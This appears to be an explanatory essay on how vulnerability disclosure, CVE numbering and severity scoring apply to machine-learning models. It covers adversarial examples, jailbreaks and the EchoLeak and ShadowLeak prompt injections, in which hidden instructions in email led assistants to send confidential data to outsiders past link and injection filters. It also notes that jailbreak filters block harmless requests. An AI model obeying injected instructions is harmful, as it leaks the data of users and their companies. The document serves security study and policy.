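In March 2020, CERT/CC published a vulnerability note about adversarial examples. The note is numbered VU#425163 in CERT/CC's own series and has no CVE number. It covers any neural network classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce the loss. Anyone who can influence such a classifier's inputs can make it give wrong answers. In known cases, this took from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing. In one case, stickers on the road made a Tesla change lanes on a closed course.

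CERT/CC's vulnerability note located the flaw "in the algorithm". CERT/CC notified no vendors and knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended training on adversarial examples, which makes attacks harder without ruling them out, and protecting the model with other security measures. The note's formal definition seems too strong, because it allows the limit on changes to the input to be arbitrarily small. A network's scores vary continuously with its input, so for almost any image, a small enough change leaves the label the same. The note's practical warning doesn't depend on that definition.

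Spring and colleagues, three of whom had helped to write the note, asked what would happen if such a flaw received a CVE number. Discovery would go on as before, but the private report would have no obvious recipient, because nobody owns gradient descent. MD5, a cryptographic algorithm with a known weakness, has a CVE entry, but a standards body maintains its specification. The nearest equivalent for gradient descent would be the researchers who published it decades ago, and they are hardly responsible for maintaining it. A coordinator also could not warn the companies that use it, because few reveal which algorithms are in their products.

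The next difficulty is how many CVE numbers to assign. Under the rules, a flawed specification gets a single number if there is no secure way to use it; otherwise, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own. Computer arithmetic with fractions, for example, causes errors that can become vulnerabilities, but programmers know how to handle it safely, so each faulty program gets its own number. Nobody knew a secure way to train a network by gradient descent, so the rules pointed to a single number covering all products that used it.

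Several analysts at CERT/CC disagreed. They considered the problem a weakness, which is a general type of mistake such as the buffer overflow, rather than a vulnerability, which is a particular case of one. MITRE lists weaknesses separately in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which already had an entry for systems that handle adversarial inputs badly. The analysts also objected that many organisations require their staff to fix every CVE entry promptly, and nobody could fix this one. The paper leaves the matter open, but the analysts seem to have the better case, because administrators can't act on an entry that covers nearly every neural network and has no fix.

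### A score of 10 or a score of 0

The basic CVSS score comes from eight questions about the "reasonable worst case". Spring and colleagues answered them for the gradient-descent flaw.

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How close must the attacker be? | Anywhere on the network | Some systems accept inputs remotely |
| How complex is the attack? | Low | Attackers can automate it |
| What privileges does it need? | None | Some systems accept inputs from anyone |
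| Must a user do something? | No | The system processes the input itself |
| Can the effects spread beyond the flawed component? | Yes | A classifier may help to steer a car |
| Harm to confidentiality | None | Left out of the example |
| Harm to integrity | High | The attacker can choose the wrong answer |
| Harm to availability | High | The car may crash |

These answers give a CVSS score of 10.0, the maximum, though the formula would give about 10.4 without the cap. The same algorithm may sort holiday photographs or steer a car, so a worst-case score has to assume the car. Spring and colleagues doubted that the score was reasonable and suspected that CVSS was at fault. CERT/CC left the score at 0 in the published note. Neither score would help the owner of a particular system decide how urgently to act.

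The team preferred a method in which each organisation sets priorities based on its own circumstances. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced CVSS-based deadlines for federal agencies with this method.

### A vulnerability in one trained model

Spring and colleagues also considered giving CVE numbers to individual trained models. Their example was a T-shirt whose printed pattern hid its wearer from two popular person detectors. A model is easier to report on than an algorithm because it is a file with a version and a publisher. The advice can also be more specific. For instance, a building's owner could switch to infrared cameras, since a heat pattern is harder to make than a printed shirt. This would mitigate the problem but leave the detector as easy to fool as before.

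At the time, every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, so every released model would have had an open CVE entry. Owners would also have struggled to tell whether they were affected, because programmers had rebuilt both detectors in several frameworks, and a scanner that checks version numbers would have missed some of the copies and the versions derived from them.

CVE-2019-8760 was a vulnerability in Face ID, which unlocks an iPhone when it recognises the owner's face. Apple fixed it by "improving Face ID machine learning models". Patching was relatively smooth because Apple controlled both the model and the product and could send every customer an update. Apple released no details, so outsiders can't tell whether the new models resisted a whole class of attacks or only the one reported.

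Machine-learning researchers usually published attacks without warning anyone, whereas security researchers usually give the vendor time to prepare a patch. Waiting is less useful if no patch is coming. Cattell and Ghosh (2024) add that a report about a model has to meet a statistical standard, so a researcher who gets one bad answer still has to show that it reflects a pattern. They also point out that many important flaws, such as bias, fall outside the usual scope of security.

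### EchoLeak, a prompt injection that got a patch

In January 2025, Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's mail and documents. An outsider could send an employee an ordinary-looking email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot might read the email and send confidential information to the outsider's server, without the employee clicking anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack got past a filter for injected instructions, a filter for links in Copilot's answers, and a limit on which websites the application could contact.

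This flaw went through every stage of the classical reporting and patching process. Microsoft tried a first fix in April, found further problems in May and then completed the repair. The public entry, CVE-2025-32711, appeared on 11 June. In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Adir Gruss of Aim said that five months was very long for such a repair. He attributed the delay partly to Microsoft having to find the right teams and explain a new kind of problem to them. Customers did not have to install anything, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

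*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5. The CVSS formula gives 7.5 to an easy remote attack that only exposes secrets. The score rises to 8.6 if the effects reach beyond the flawed component, and to 9.3 if the attacker can also alter some data. Analysts could reasonably disagree about whether either condition holds for an assistant that works across a company's files.

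Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known prompt injection to cause data theft from a system in use, though the only known thefts were demonstrations by researchers. Willison (2025) saw EchoLeak as a variant of attacks already found in a dozen products.

Microsoft could patch Copilot because the attack relied on ordinary software as well as on a model that would follow a stranger's instructions. That software, which Microsoft's programmers could change, brought outside mail to the model and let data leave. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft began removing some kinds of links and images from outside content, and reportedly let companies keep outside messages away from Copilot in some settings. Like the controls in the operating-system designs, these changes work outside the model. The model may still follow a stranger's instructions as readily as before, and Gruss thought a lasting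 fix would require redesigning agents.

A fix therefore closes only one route. In ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's research agent, the stolen data left from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' computers might have seen nothing. OpenAI closed that route in August 2025. In October, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) listed another Copilot command injection flaw, also scored 9.3, although it is unclear from the entry whether the flaw involved a prompt. The self-copying Word document described earlier still worked after two of Microsoft's fixes.

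Some vulnerability entries for machine-learning systems look like those for ordinary software. GCVE's *CWE-1427* includes a flaw in GitLab that let an attacker use prompt injection to read a private discussion. The flaw's entry lists the affected versions, such as those from 16.0 up to but not including 17.6.5, so an administrator can check a version number and upgrade.

### Retraining as a patch

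When the flaw is in the model's own behaviour, the closest thing to a patch is further training on examples of the attack. A software patch usually changes a few lines, and programmers can test the parts of the program that depend on them. Training changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks, so nobody can list in advance which other answers will change.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The share of sensitive questions that the model answered directly fell from 21% to 5%, which was probably intended. But the share of its programming answers that would run exactly as written also fell, from 52% to 10%, largely because the newer version put formatting marks around the code. A person can ignore those marks, but software that runs the model's output automatically would have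 stopped working. OpenAI did not reveal what it had changed, so the study can't show that safety training caused either effect, but it does show how much a customer's results can change between versions of a model with the same name.

Retraining may also stop only the attack that somebody reported. The filters in *Rapid Response* blocked fresh copies of a known jailbreak far better than altered versions. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reportedly got Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, to find software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic then trained a new filter that, according to Resilient Cyber, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, a figure that a US government institute checked. That is a good result, but it doesn't measure protection against other techniques. The model's filters also block many harmless requests by design. Resilient Cyber's author triggered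 one while looking for research papers on jailbreaks.

How far a patch can reach depends on how the developer distributes the model. A company that runs the model on its own servers can replace every copy at once, but a developer that publishes the weights cannot recall them. Owners of old software usually want the patch because the flaw endangers them, whereas someone who downloaded a model to misuse it has an incentive to keep the unpatched version.

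### What developers and the CVE programme accept

Companies often run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. When OpenAI opened its programme in 2023, it excluded jailbreaks and harmful answers, saying they were not separate bugs it could fix directly. Google's programme for AI products, announced in October 2025, pays for attacks that make a product take unauthorised actions or leak private data, but also excludes jailbreaks and objectionable content. Anthropic's rewards for universal jailbreaks show that a company can pay for jailbreak reports if it defines success narrowly enough.

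NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes a similar distinction for CVE numbers, arguing that models should almost never receive them. To qualify, a model would have to fail at its intended function in a way that breaks a security guarantee, and the problem would have to be specific enough to that model for a number to help users fix it. NVIDIA argues that a model that misreads an altered image is applying its weights as trained, and that the application should have limited who could query it. NVIDIA allows one exception, for a deliberately planted backdoor, because it sits in a particular file that users can identify and avoid.

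This fits EchoLeak well, but NVIDIA publishes models and so has an interest in keeping them off the list. The Face ID entry is a counterexample, since Apple fixed the flaw with a better model. A small company that rents a model can add controls around it but cannot retrain it, so some flaws will persist unless the model's developer hears about them.

The CVE programme has moved towards the same view but has not settled on a final rule. In December 2024, a board member warned that other organisations might decide which AI flaws count if the programme did not (CVE Program, 2024). By October 2025, a working group had drafted a guide covering prompt injection and unsafe loading of model files. The group thought that most problems arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves (CVE Board, 2025). Prompt injection now has its own weakness entry, CWE-1427, though CIRCL's *Common Weakness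 Enumeration* cautions that jailbreaks and instructions from third-party sources may have a different root cause.

AI has created a separate problem for the CVE Program by finding flaws in ordinary software. More than 700 people registered for a forum on the subject in July 2026, where participants described a sharp rise in reports, many of them duplicates or false alarms (CVE Program, 2026).

Other schemes cover what the CVE list leaves out. MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems, with case studies. Because it describes methods rather than flaws in particular products, it can include attacks that no vendor knows how to fix. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a broader reporting system, with a standard form for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI, disclosure programmes that accept more than conventional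 security bugs, and a way to pass each report to everyone the flaw affects. Sharing reports matters because an attack on one company's model often works on another's.

Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, is also drafting a severity score for jailbreaks, modelled on CVSS. It has four criteria:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what a user could do with other available tools;
- how many different harmful tasks it works for;
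- how little skill and effort it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily someone could find out about it.

The Fable 5 case shows why a shared scale might help. After the Amazon report, the US government imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access worldwide. Anthropic's own tests found that several weaker models could do the same things, so the jailbreak would score low on the first criterion. But companies that score jailbreaks of their own models have a reason to score them low. Resilient Cyber points out that the criteria also leave out what the model is connected to. The same jailbreak is a much smaller problem in a customer-service chatbot than in an agent that controls a company's servers.

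### Whether tricking a model is hacking

Whether manipulating a model counts as breaching a computer is also a legal question. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, under which Morris was convicted, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or going beyond the access one has. It also forbids deliberately causing damage by sending a computer a program, information, code or command. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo et al., 2018) examines how these rules apply to adversarial examples. Someone who alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it doesn't log in to the car's computer, but the computer receives false information and the car may crash.

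A narrow reading of the law might leave serious attacks unpunished and give companies less reason to protect their models. A broad reading might turn a shoplifter who wears make-up to confuse a store's cameras into a computer criminal and deter researchers from testing systems for flaws.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court narrowly interpreted one provision of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A police officer had taken money to look up a number plate in a database he was allowed to use. The court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the provision covers entering areas of a computer that are off limits, not using permitted areas for an improper purpose.

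That reasoning suggests different answers for different attacks. EchoLeak looks most like conventional hacking, because an outsider would obtain files he had no right to read. A subscriber who jailbreaks a chatbot is closer to the police officer, because he has access to the service but uses it in a way its owner forbids. The case of the altered stop sign depends on the separate rule about damage, which the court did not decide. Prosecutors can often use other laws, as with the man in wigs who got past a face-recognition service as part of an unemployment fraud.

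The uncertainty most affects people who test models without permission to report flaws. Longpre and colleagues therefore ask companies for legal safe harbours, promises not to take action against researchers who follow agreed rules. Such a promise can prevent a lawsuit by the company that makes it, but a prosecutor could still bring charges.
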